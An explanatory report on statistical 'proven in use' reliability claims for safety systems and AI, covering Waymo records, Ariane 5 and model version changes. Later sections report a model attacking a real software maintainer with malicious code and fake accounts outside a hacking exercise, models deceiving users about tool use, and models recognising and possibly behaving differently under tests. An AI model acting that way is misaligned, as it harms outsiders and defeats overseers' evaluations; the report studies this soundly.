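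Engineers can also put the prior confidence in a different component. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system with two channels. A complex channel does the work, and a very simple channel can bring the system to a safe state if the complex one fails, so nobody has to believe that the complex channel is perfect. Suppose that the complex channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, that the simple channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault, and that there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that something disables both together. The overall chance of failure is then about 1.1 in 100,000. A plant could use an AI system as the complex channel and a hard-wired pressure switch as the simple one. The AI system would then need 3,000 demands without a failure instead of several hundred thousand.

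### Confidence bootstrapping

An operator that can't collect enough evidence before starting can start on a small scale. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calls this "confidence bootstrapping". Modest initial confidence justifies a small amount of operation, and if nothing goes wrong, that record justifies more operation.

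Their method, which builds on the formula above, calculates how much more the system can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit. They call this amount the confidence horizon. It is a multiple of the clean operation so far, and the multiple depends on how confident the operator was at the start that the system had no faults. The table shows the prior confidence needed.

| Further operation, as a multiple of the clean record | For a 90% chance of no mishap | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
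|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 times | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the bottom row, the operator has to start out almost as confident as it wants to become. The operating record is much more useful for predicting the near future.

Bishop and colleagues apply this to driverless vehicles in a restricted setting, such as heavy trucks in a mine. In their example, an operator runs five trucks for two years, or 120 vehicle-months, without a mishap. Because it was 92 per cent sure at the start that the trucks had no dangerous faults, it can now be 95 per cent sure of another 600 vehicle-months without a mishap. Five trucks would take ten years to complete those 600 vehicle-months, but if the operator adds ten trucks a month, the fleet will complete them in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps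 the period covered by this confidence above 15 months. In both cases, the period starts to lengthen again as the larger fleet adds to the record.

Suppose a factory produces vehicles at a constant rate and their record supports k times as much further operation. In calendar time, the record then supports a further period of √(k + 1) − 1 times the time since production began. With k = 5, a year without a mishap supports about another year and a half.

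Nobody can be very confident that a car will perform perfectly on public roads, so Bishop and colleagues suggest an approximation for the early tests. Suppose the developer is 80 per cent sure that a car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90 per cent chance that the next test period will be free of accidents. It can then plan up to three times as much driving as it has already completed without an accident. For example, it could run one car for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. If there are no accidents, those 13 vehicle-months support another 39, or a little over four months for the nine cars.

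This is a sensible way to introduce something new, and the same arithmetic would work for an AI agent's tasks if neither the model nor the tasks changed. An agent that had completed 1,000 tasks could go on to another 3,000, but not to 3 million. The weak point is the initial 80 per cent. If the true figure is 40 per cent, the fleet grows much too fast, and the operator may not find out until a mishap occurs.

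### How many demands AI systems meet

A shutdown system that acts once a year faces about 30 demands in 30 years of service. The driverless taxi company Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to the regulator's figures in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If each ride counted as one demand, one day without a failure would provide more than the 46,000 demands needed for SIL 4 at 99 per cent confidence.

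The comparison is misleading, though, because functions in constant use are rated by failures per hour, and the record needed to meet that standard takes much longer to build. A SIL 4 function may fail on as many as 1 demand in 10,000, which is very safe for a shutdown system that is needed 30 times in its life. At the same failure rate per ride, a taxi service giving 50,000 rides a day would have five dangerous failures a day.

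Developers can also choose what to count. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) compares failure claims about coins, safety functions, self-driving cars and language models. For a language model, the unit might be a task, a conversation, a response, a token (a word or part of one) or an hour. A developer can count a million conversations of 500 tokens each as half a billion trials, but a user who wants to know whether the next conversation will go wrong has only a million trials to go on.

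The volume of requests is still very useful for failures that are common and easy to see. If an assistant handles 10 million requests a day and sends back an empty reply once in 100,000 requests, it will do so 100 times a day, and the developer will know within hours. If the requests were independent, a whole day without an empty reply would put the rate below 1 in 3 million at 95 per cent confidence, which is evidence that few makers of industrial equipment ever get.

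Suppose that one request in a million comes from a plant operator who asks whether a pressure reading calls for an emergency shutdown. If the assistant gets ten such requests a day, it would take 300 days to collect 3,000. If it answered one in ten of them wrongly, these failures would make up only one in 10 million requests overall. That average looks excellent, but the error rate would be terrible for the plant. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a way of estimating the performance of machine-learning components, therefore uses a separate failure probability for each type of situation. This represents the risk more accurately, but it leaves very little data for rare situations.

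Many of the trials are also near-copies of one another. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses 9,000 responses from each model in one analysis, but they come from only 90 prompts, each repeated 100 times. The repetition suits the paper's purpose, which is to measure how often a model fails when given the same prompt repeatedly. But passing all 9,000 would not show that a model's failure rate on new prompts is below 1 in 3,000. As with the agent that did 30 jobs 1,000 times each, the record might amount to only 90 independent trials, which would support only a claim that the rate is below about 1 in 30.

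Ordinary use has the same problem. Driverless cars check their planned movements several times a second, so one pedestrian at a crossing can produce dozens of nearly identical decisions, which a careful assessor would count as one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) analyses decisions of this kind and describes the usual assumption that they are independent as "only approximate, at best".

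A short record of success is weak evidence of reliability, as *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) shows for AI agents. If people have approved an agent's actions ten times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 25.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.5 per cent takes about 600 clean approvals. Heavy use builds up this evidence quickly, but failures build up just as quickly. Even after 600 clean approvals, an agent that failed 0.5 per cent of the time would average five failures in its next 1,000 actions, with a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one.

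### Injuries and deaths in Waymo's record

Driverless taxis have the best public record of any AI system in a safety role. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that Waymo's cars drove 271 million miles without a driver through June 2026 and had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo puts the reduction at 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers.

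Chance would typically move a count of 185 by no more than about 15 per cent either way, so it cannot explain a reduction of 82 per cent. Waymo could have shown much earlier that it had fewer injury crashes than human drivers. At the rates above, about 2 million miles would usually have been enough for 95 per cent confidence. Waymo now drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so it covers 2 million in under four days.

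The company chose the comparison itself, but its result has some outside support. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. This reduction is smaller than the company's, though the two analyses may not count the same kinds of crash.

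Americans suffer about one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 271 million miles, compared with the 1,026 injury crashes. That rate is a national average, and the streets where Waymo operates may differ from it. Bishop and colleagues note that a developer needs 275 million miles without a death to show at 95 per cent confidence that its cars are no more deadly than the average driver. With one death, it needs about 435 million.

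Driving 275 million miles used to look out of reach. Strigini (2021) equated it to 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, put Waymo's total at just over 20 million miles at the time. At its current pace, Waymo covers 275 million miles in less than 17 months. But it reached this pace by carrying passengers, so the evidence about deaths is arriving years after the decision to let the cars on the road.

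Matching the average driver is also a modest goal. To show that its cars cause 82 per cent fewer deaths than average drivers do, in line with the reduction in injury crashes, Waymo would need about 1.5 billion miles without a death, which would take more than seven years at the current pace. Cars exactly that safe would have only a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without a death.

Bishop and colleagues cite a conservative Bayesian calculation that reduces the 275 million miles to 69 million if the assessor is already 90 per cent sure that the cars are 100 times safer than the target. It is hard to see what could justify that belief about a new kind of vehicle that relies on machine learning.

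The 271 million miles amount to about 11 million hours at the average speed of 25 miles an hour that Strigini assumes. If none of those hours had included a dangerous failure, they would support SIL 2 under the SIL table, but not SIL 3, which needs 30 million hours. The cars presumably ran many versions of the software over that distance, so each version's record is shorter.

Injury figures may be a poor guide to how many deaths driverless cars will cause. Vehicle safety researchers often use frequent events to predict rare ones, but Bishop and colleagues regard the link between such indicators and actual accidents as the main open problem. Among human drivers, speeding, drink and inattention cause both injuries and deaths, so the two tend to fall together. A driverless car may avoid nearly all of those crashes and still have a rare fault, such as failing to recognise an overturned lorry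 at full speed. That fault could cause most of the deaths while hardly changing the injury figures.

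## Whether past and future operating conditions match

Waymo's cars drove their 271 million miles in particular cities, at the speeds and in the weather typical of those places. An injury rate based on those miles depends on the conditions as well as the cars, so it can't be assumed to hold for the same cars on mountain roads in winter. Every failure rate depends in this way on the system's operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions it encounters in use.

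### A rare input that becomes common

Suppose the controller in the pressure vessel's shutdown system always fails when two pressure readings arrive with the same time stamp, and handles everything else correctly. Matching time stamps occur on one demand in a million in the old plants, but on one in a thousand in the new plant, which has a faster network.

Old plants: 1/1,000,000 × 1 = 1 failure per 1,000,000 demands

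New plant: 1/1,000 × 1 = 1 failure per 1,000 demands

The controller and its fault are the same in the old plants and the new one. In the old plants, the controller has a 97 per cent chance of completing 30,000 demands without a failure, and a failure-free run of that length is enough to support SIL 4 at 95 per cent confidence. In the new plant, its failure rate is on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Yet an engineer comparing the plants might well call the conditions similar, because 999 of every 1,000 demands in the new plant look just like those in the old plants.

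Bishop, in *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*, a 2017 mailing-list discussion, gives a rule for such changes. Let p(i) be the share of demands of type i in the record, p′(i) their share in the new use, and f(i) the chance that the system fails on one. The new probability of failure is then:

Σ p′(i) × f(i) ≤ [largest p′(i)/p(i)] × Σ p(i) × f(i)

The sum on the right is the old probability of failure. An engineer can therefore get a limit for the new conditions by multiplying the limit supported by the old record by the largest increase in the frequency of any type of demand. In the example, 30,000 clean demands put the old limit at 1 in 10,000, and the increase is a factor of 1,000. The new limit is 1 in 10, which is the weakest claim SIL 1 allows. If a type of demand never occurred in the record, the engineer has to assume the system will fail on it every time.

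Bishop also points out that extra tests of rare demands make the result less sensitive to a change of profile. Suppose the pressure rises slowly in 90 per cent of the recorded demands, quickly in 9.9 per cent and almost instantly in 0.1 per cent. At the new plant, the shares are 80, 19 and 1 per cent. The instant rises have become ten times as common, so the limit is ten times weaker. About 270 successful extra tests would have raised the share of instant rises in the 30,000 demands to 1 per cent. The quick rises would then show the largest increase, about twofold.

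The calculation requires a complete list of demand types and their frequencies. According to Bishop, engineers can compile one in highly constrained settings such as nuclear protection, where the plant's safety analysis already sets out which incidents cause demands and how often. In other settings, engineers may fail to list an input that matters.

### Ariane 5

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence started. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

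The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried an active unit and a backup with identical hardware and software, and the design was practically the same as on Ariane 4. Part of the software aligned the sensors on the launch pad and served no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets it still ran for about 40 seconds of flight, so that launch teams could resume an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

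The alignment code calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might be too large for such a conversion. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the velocity value, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent and believed these three would stay well within their limits. They were right about Ariane 4, which could not build up enough horizontal velocity in its first 40 seconds to exceed the limit.

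Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. A value that depended on this velocity overflowed in the backup unit, which shut down, and the active unit did the same a fraction of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up under the aerodynamic forces. Shutting down a unit after an error makes sense if a random hardware failure caused it, because the backup probably still works. Here both units had the same systematic fault, and the same conditions triggered it in each.

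Schäbe and Braband count 116 Ariane 4 flights up to 2003 and assume that each lasted an hour. The total of 116 hours is far too little for any SIL. More flights would not have helped, because the condition that triggered the Ariane 5 failure could not occur on an Ariane 4 trajectory but would have occurred on any Ariane 5 flight that followed the planned trajectory.

The supplier had tested the units under environmental stresses greater than those expected on Ariane 5. But the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody tested the software against it. The engineers also used software models instead of the real units in simulations of the complete flight, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted their technical reasons but saw "a definite risk" in treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation.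 A ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault, and simulations after the accident reproduced it. The board recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests, and identifying every unstated assumption in the code about the values it would receive.

### A sensor used within its specification

Ariane 5's trajectory was missing from the specification. Ladkin criticised IEC 61508's conditions using a hypothetical temperature sensor that fails in a new environment even though that environment is within the sensor's specification.

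The supplier has installed 100 sensors with the current software over the past year and has logged more than half a million hours without a dangerous failure. That is enough for SIL 1 even at 99 per cent confidence. The air around these sensors is normally about 100 °C. When something goes wrong in a plant, the temperature can reach 500 °C for several hours, with caustic substances in the air. The operators then shut the plant down, and the sensor's software starts afresh when they restart the plant.

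At the new plant, such heat is normal for a few hours every day. The supplier designed the sensor for it, so the assessor accepts the conditions as sufficiently similar. The supplier has also had to replace some auxiliary chips that the manufacturer no longer makes, but has excellent evidence that the new chips carry out the old instructions exactly as before.

In harsh conditions, however, the new chips report errors more often than the old ones did. Sometimes four errors arrive at once, and the third time this happens, the log overflows and the software stops. The old plants shut down after every hot spell, before it happened a third time. The new plant keeps running, and the sensor fails about once every two weeks, about 300 times as often as SIL 1 allows.

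The failure happened only because the new chips, the frequent heat and the absence of restarts were combined. An engineer who compared the old and new conditions one at a time would probably have found nothing wrong. The temperature range had not changed, only how often the sensor reached the top of it and what happened afterwards.

Matching operating conditions more closely also leaves fewer hours to count. In Ladkin's continuation, the supplier corrects the software and sells another 100 sensors to plants like the new one. After a year, it has half a million failure-free hours in the right environment, but the next customer needs SIL 2, which requires 3 million. The supplier can only ask the customer to come back in two or three years, so the customer buys from a competitor that keeps poorer records but has the right design paperwork.

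### Hidden dependencies

Some critical software has a maintenance mode that gives technicians access to its internal data. While the mode is on, the software usually fails to perform its critical function. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, and a customer may not know the combination. In Ladkin and Littlewood's example, the developer leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating history, which seems sensible. The customer's operating profile is identical to the one in that history, except that the customer's plant happens to produce the combination from time to time, and the software then fails.

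Ladkin and Littlewood add in a footnote that a malicious insider who knew the combination could keep the software out of action almost continuously. An operating record may show how often a trigger occurs by accident, but an attacker can produce it whenever they want.

Their other example is a program whose developer had avoided any functions known to use the satellite navigation signal. It still failed soon after the assessors switched on a jammer, much as the ship's radar failed when researchers jammed the signal.

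Reading the logs more carefully would probably not have revealed this dependency, because the signal was presumably always present. If a condition never varied in the record, the record contains no evidence about whether it matters. Ariane 4's low horizontal velocity and the restarts after every hot spell were both conditions of this kind. To find out whether such a condition matters, somebody has to suspect that it does and change it on purpose, as the assessors did with the jammer.

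### Identical or similar

Ladkin and Littlewood demand an identical distribution of inputs because of cases like the maintenance mode. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out almost every claim, because no two plants have exactly the same distribution of pressures, and a single plant's may differ between summer and winter. Schäbe and Braband require only a similar environment, which is achievable but leaves much to the assessor's judgement. The assessor in the sensor example would have accepted the environment as similar.

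Bishop's rule lets engineers use an old record despite known differences in operating conditions. If no type of demand becomes more than twice as common, the limit from the old record doubles, and the owner can offset this with twice as many failure-free demands. What counts as "sufficiently close" then depends on how much stronger the record is than it needs to be. A record that only just supports SIL 2 allows no differences, but one ten times longer allows some type of demand to become ten times as common.

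When the effects of a difference in operating conditions are unknown, somebody has to analyse the product. On Ariane 5, this would have meant working out the largest value each of the three unprotected variables could reach on the new trajectory. The necessary information existed, and the engineers had already done half the work for Ariane 4.

An engineer with access to the program can also compare how often the old and new uses run each part of the code. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, uses the differences to calculate a new limit on the failure rate, without having to classify every input. In a later message, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, Bishop (2013) warned that a radically different profile can increase the failure rate massively, but that tests spread fairly across the code make the limit much less sensitive to such a change. Counting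 how often code runs would not have been enough for Ariane 5, because the faulty conversion also ran on every Ariane 4 flight and only its input values changed.

The owner can also force the conditions to match. If the record covers pressures up to 60 bar and rates of rise up to 5 bar a second, a simple device in front of the controller can close the inlet valve whenever a reading goes outside those ranges. The plant may occasionally shut down unnecessarily, but the controller never has to handle an input outside the recorded ranges of pressure and rate of rise.

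### A classifier with one fixed job

A frozen model that reads one pressure gauge through one fixed camera could meet this condition about as well as conventional equipment. Engineers can list what varies: the reading, the daylight, dirt on the glass, and vibration of the mounting. Most of the service record will come from normal pressures, so they would also need to connect the gauge to a calibrated pressure source and run it through the emergency range.

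Salako and Muhammad show how finely an assessor might have to divide a more complicated profile. In their example, a monitor in a driverless car either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The log records the software version and driving conditions for each decision, and the assessor uses only decisions made under one narrow set of conditions, such as dry city streets by day, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second. A decision at 15.1 metres per second belongs to a different set. In their invented data, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions under the chosen conditions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers.

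Even that may be too coarse. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 situations were dangerous and the monitor missed 2 of them. At a busier junction where danger is ten times as common, the same monitor would miss 20 dangers in 50,000 decisions. An assessor could allow for this if the log recorded missed dangers separately from unnecessary interventions, but not if it recorded only "four failures".

An engineer may sort images by rain and daylight even though a neural network's errors depend on a reflection that nobody noticed. Counting how often each part of the code runs helps little, because a typical network performs much the same arithmetic on every image.

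### General-purpose models

Nobody can write a complete operational profile for a general-purpose language model. People can ask it about anything, new users bring new kinds of work, and developers connect it to new tools. Some users also search for prompts that make the model misbehave, and once they find one, they can reuse it as often as they like.

Past use can still be a good guide to ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took past ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. In effect, they used old traffic as the operational profile for a new model. They estimated how often the model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, including producing forbidden content and deceiving users about its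 use of tools. They compared these forecasts with the rates after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, so the forecast was off by a factor of 21, which is more than the width of a SIL band.

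Most of the large errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live service, not from changes in what people asked. When Williams and colleagues kept the model and the test set-up the same and changed only the conversations, from those of GPT-5.2's users to those of GPT-5.4's, the largest error was about a factor of 2.5. For the larger errors, they mainly suspect the software that generated the replies. A record for the same model can therefore mislead if the software around it is different.

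An error of a factor of 2.5 would be tolerable for many claims, given a long enough record. Public conversations from 2023 and 2024 worked fairly well even though they came from a different group of users two or three years earlier, with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. But for the median type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a release than from one release to the next, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this.

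The study also excluded some of the most difficult conditions from its main forecasts, including business customers and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues caution against applying the results to models with substantially new abilities or tools. They also note that a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. Safety functions exist for rare events, so good results on average chat traffic are of limited use to the owner of the pressure vessel.

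### Short questions and long tasks

A change in the type of work can matter much more than a change of users. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found an example while investigating a July 2026 incident. AISI had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

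In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

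Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. A developer could therefore collect a million correct answers about what a model is allowed to do and still have very little evidence about how it behaves in a long task.

### Models that recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent, and Opus 5.5, also a newer Anthropic model, never did.

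This may be a large improvement. But the newer Anthropic models also wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a behavioural test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising such tests.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. As *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out, a model may behave badly in a simulation because its actions have no consequences there. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, attempted the attack in 32 per cent of runs, and in 89 per cent its reasoning included a statement that the results from its tools were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of a problem. An assessor of a proven-in-use claim should likewise count failures in recognisable tests, but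 be much slower to give credit for successes.

Ordinary tests are easy for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort records of its own work, it labelled 99 to 100 per cent of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5 per cent of real conversations. The clues were often as simple as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The model labelled replays of real conversations as tests at close to the rate for the real conversations, which makes replays a better source of evidence than invented tests.

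It is less clear whether recognition changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues, in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues that found small effects at most in open-weight models, which anyone can download. After experiments on 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that how well a model recognises a test can differ substantially from how much its behaviour changes as a result. An assessor therefore has to measure any change in behaviour for the model in question rather than infer it from recognition.

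That is difficult because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges about its own measurements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its safety argument the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

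If a model behaves differently under test, its operational profile must include whether it is being observed. Suppose it fails on 1 task in 100,000 when it recognises a test and on 1 in 1,000 otherwise. It has a 74 per cent chance of completing 30,000 recognisable tests without a failure. If it does, the developer could claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, but the true rate in unobserved use would be ten times that limit. More tests of the same kind would lower the claimed limit without changing the true rate in unobserved use.

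A record from ordinary service is much less vulnerable to this problem, as long as people look for failures afterwards and the model has no sign during the task that they will. The second condition is not met when an agent has to submit every plan to a human reviewer.

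## Whether the system is still the one that earned the record

A service record applies to one version of a product as well as to one set of operating conditions. Suppose the controller in the pressure vessel's shutdown system has handled 3,000 demands in other plants without a failure, all with version 2 of its program. The supplier then finds a fault that could delay the trip by a second, corrects it and ships version 3. Under IEC 61508, none of the 3,000 demands count towards version 3's record, even though most people would expect it to be at least as good as version 2.

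In the urn model, correcting a fault paints some of the black balls (the inputs the program mishandles) white, but it may also paint some white ones black, because programmers sometimes introduce new faults while removing old ones. The zero-failure formula assumes the share of black balls stays the same throughout the record and afterwards, so an engineer can't apply it across a repair.

After the temperature sensor failed every two weeks in its new plant, its supplier fixed the overflowing log and called the result version 1.5. Ladkin gives version 1.5 no credit for the hours that version 1.4 ran. Half a million failure-free hours had not revealed this fault, so nobody knew how many others remained, and version 1.4 had by then been "disproven in use".

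This rule rewards suppliers who don't change their software. In Ladkin's story, the competitor who wins the next SIL 2 contract never changes its program. Another customer wants the repaired sensor for a SIL 2 function because the supplier investigated the failure so thoroughly. Ladkin leaves open whether the supplier should sell it to her.

### Impact analysis

Engineers relax the rule by using impact analysis to work out how a change to one component could affect the rest of the system. If the part that performs the safety function is unchanged and the new code cannot affect it, they can argue that the part's record still counts.

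Suppose a new release of the transmitter's software only translates the menus into German. An engineer can check that the compiled code that calculates the pressure is byte-for-byte identical to the old code. The engineer also has to check that the menu code cannot write to the memory this calculation uses, and that scrolling through the menus cannot delay a reading. If all this holds, the change is irrelevant to the safety function.

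Ladkin's supplier had a harder case, but its program was modular. The supplier kept the part that processed the sensor data and rewrote the logging part from scratch. Its impact analysis found no harmful interaction between the two, and it had specifications and some mathematical proofs for the part it kept. Even so, it did not add the old version's operating hours to the new version's. It justified the first sales of version 1.5 by analysis, and made proven-in-use claims for SIL 1 only after the new version had run for 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred sensors running continuously would reach that total in about four months.

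Impact analysis can also miss some effects of a change. The supplier's replacement chips carried out the old instructions correctly but reported errors more often in the heat, so an engineer has to check timing, error handling and memory use as well as the results of calculations.

A proven-in-use claim also depends on knowing which version is running where. A checklist from the 61508 Association (2023) calls for records that justify every modification by referring to its impact analysis, and for a check that new software has completely replaced the old. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that a phased update can leave several versions operating in one fleet. A claimant would then have to count each version's hours separately.

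### Carrying evidence across a change

Discarding a whole record because of a small change seems wasteful. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) accept in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that a small change can drastically reduce reliability, but point out that this is rare. The old record is therefore still relevant, but less so, and it is hard to say how much less.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, start with an assessor who knows that the old system fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and is 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. The assessor knows nothing else about the new system. Conservative Bayesian inference takes the worst case that fits these beliefs, which is that the new system is exactly as good as the old one if it is no worse, and fails every time if it is worse:

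90% × 1/1,000 + 10% × 1 ≈ 1/10

A 10 per cent doubt about the change has made the failure probability a hundred times higher. This is absurdly pessimistic, but a few tests correct most of it, because a system that fails every time would fail the first one. After 10 clean tests the worst case is about 1 in 200, and after 1,000 it is close to 1 in 1,000 again. (These two figures also allow a 1 per cent doubt about the old system's failure probability.)

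More tests cannot bring the worst case below 1 in 1,000, because the assessor has given no reason to think either system might be better than that. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of having no faults, 10,000 failure-free tests of the new system lower the worst case to about 1 in 27,000.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against taking the old system's range of likely failure probabilities as the starting point for the new one and updating it with new tests. This can be too optimistic even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, because a partial repair can turn a frequent failure, which tests would soon expose, into a rare one that they would probably miss. In one of their examples, after 100,000 demands without a failure, this method gives an expected failure probability of 1 in 112,000, but the worst case is 1 in 38,000.

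### How much the old record is worth

Salako and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a driverless car. The developer wants 95 per cent confidence that the car has no more than one fatal event per 100 million miles, which is roughly the human rate. Before any driving, the developer is 90 per cent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than that rate. If the car had no predecessor, it would need to drive 75.5 million miles without a fatal event.

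Now suppose an earlier version has driven 460 million miles without one. The developer has the same 90 per cent confidence in each version separately, and some further confidence that the new one is no worse than the old. Their formula then gives these distances for the new version:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Miles the new version must drive without a fatal event |
|---|---|
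| 97% | None |
| 95% | 17 million |
| 93% | 53 million |
| 91% | 80 million |

A few percentage points of confidence in the change matter more than hundreds of millions of miles of driving. At 95 per cent confidence, the old record saves more than three-quarters of the driving the new version would otherwise need. At 91 per cent, the new version has to drive slightly further than a car with no predecessor.

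A longer record for the old version can even increase the number of miles the new version needs. With 10 billion clean miles by the old version and 95 per cent confidence in the change, the new version would need about 112 million. This happens because the assumptions allow for an exceptionally good old version and a merely poor new one, and this possibility gets more weight the better the old version looks.

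Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) avoid this odd result in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* by making a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one must not depend on how good the old one turns out to be. Adding an independent pressure switch that can also close the vessel's inlet valve would normally qualify. Unless the switch interferes with the rest of the system, the new system fails to close the valve only when the old one would have failed too.

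Under this assumption, a longer record for the old version always helps, but before the new version has run, the confidence an assessor can claim in it can only approach their confidence that it is no worse than the old one. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that it is no worse can therefore claim no more than 95 per cent confidence at the start, even if the old version has handled a billion demands without failure.

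Old evidence can count for much less than new evidence even if the system stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car that has operated in winter and will now operate in summer. With 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software changes for future work.

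Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) found in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* that old evidence is most useful while the new version has little experience of its own. It therefore suits the staged growth that Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed for new fleets. The old record and the impact analysis could justify a small first deployment of the new version, whose own record would then justify a larger one.

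All these results depend on how confident we are that the change did no harm. Salako and colleagues would base that confidence on how often similar changes to systems of similar complexity have reduced reliability. A maker of industrial controllers may have decades of such history, but an AI developer has much less and would also have to decide what counts as a similar change.

### What makes up an AI system's configuration

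The version number of a conventional controller's software identifies nearly everything that determines its behaviour. The name of an AI model identifies its weights at best, and sometimes not even those. Suppose a plant uses a language model to advise operators on emergency shutdowns. Any of these changes could alter its advice while the name on the screen stays the same:

| Part of the configuration | Example of a change |
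|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further on recent conversations |
| System instructions | A manager adds a line telling it to avoid unnecessary alarms |
| Tools | The pressure database starts returning kilopascals instead of bar |
| Retrieved data | An engineer uploads a revised operating manual |
| Memory | The model saves a note that transmitter PT-101 tends to read high |
| Sampling settings | A programmer lets the model choose unlikely words more often |
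| Safeguards | A new filter blocks questions that mention explosions |

Most of the people making these changes would not think they were modifying a safety system. The memory can change even if nobody at the plant does anything, because the model writes to it in ordinary use.

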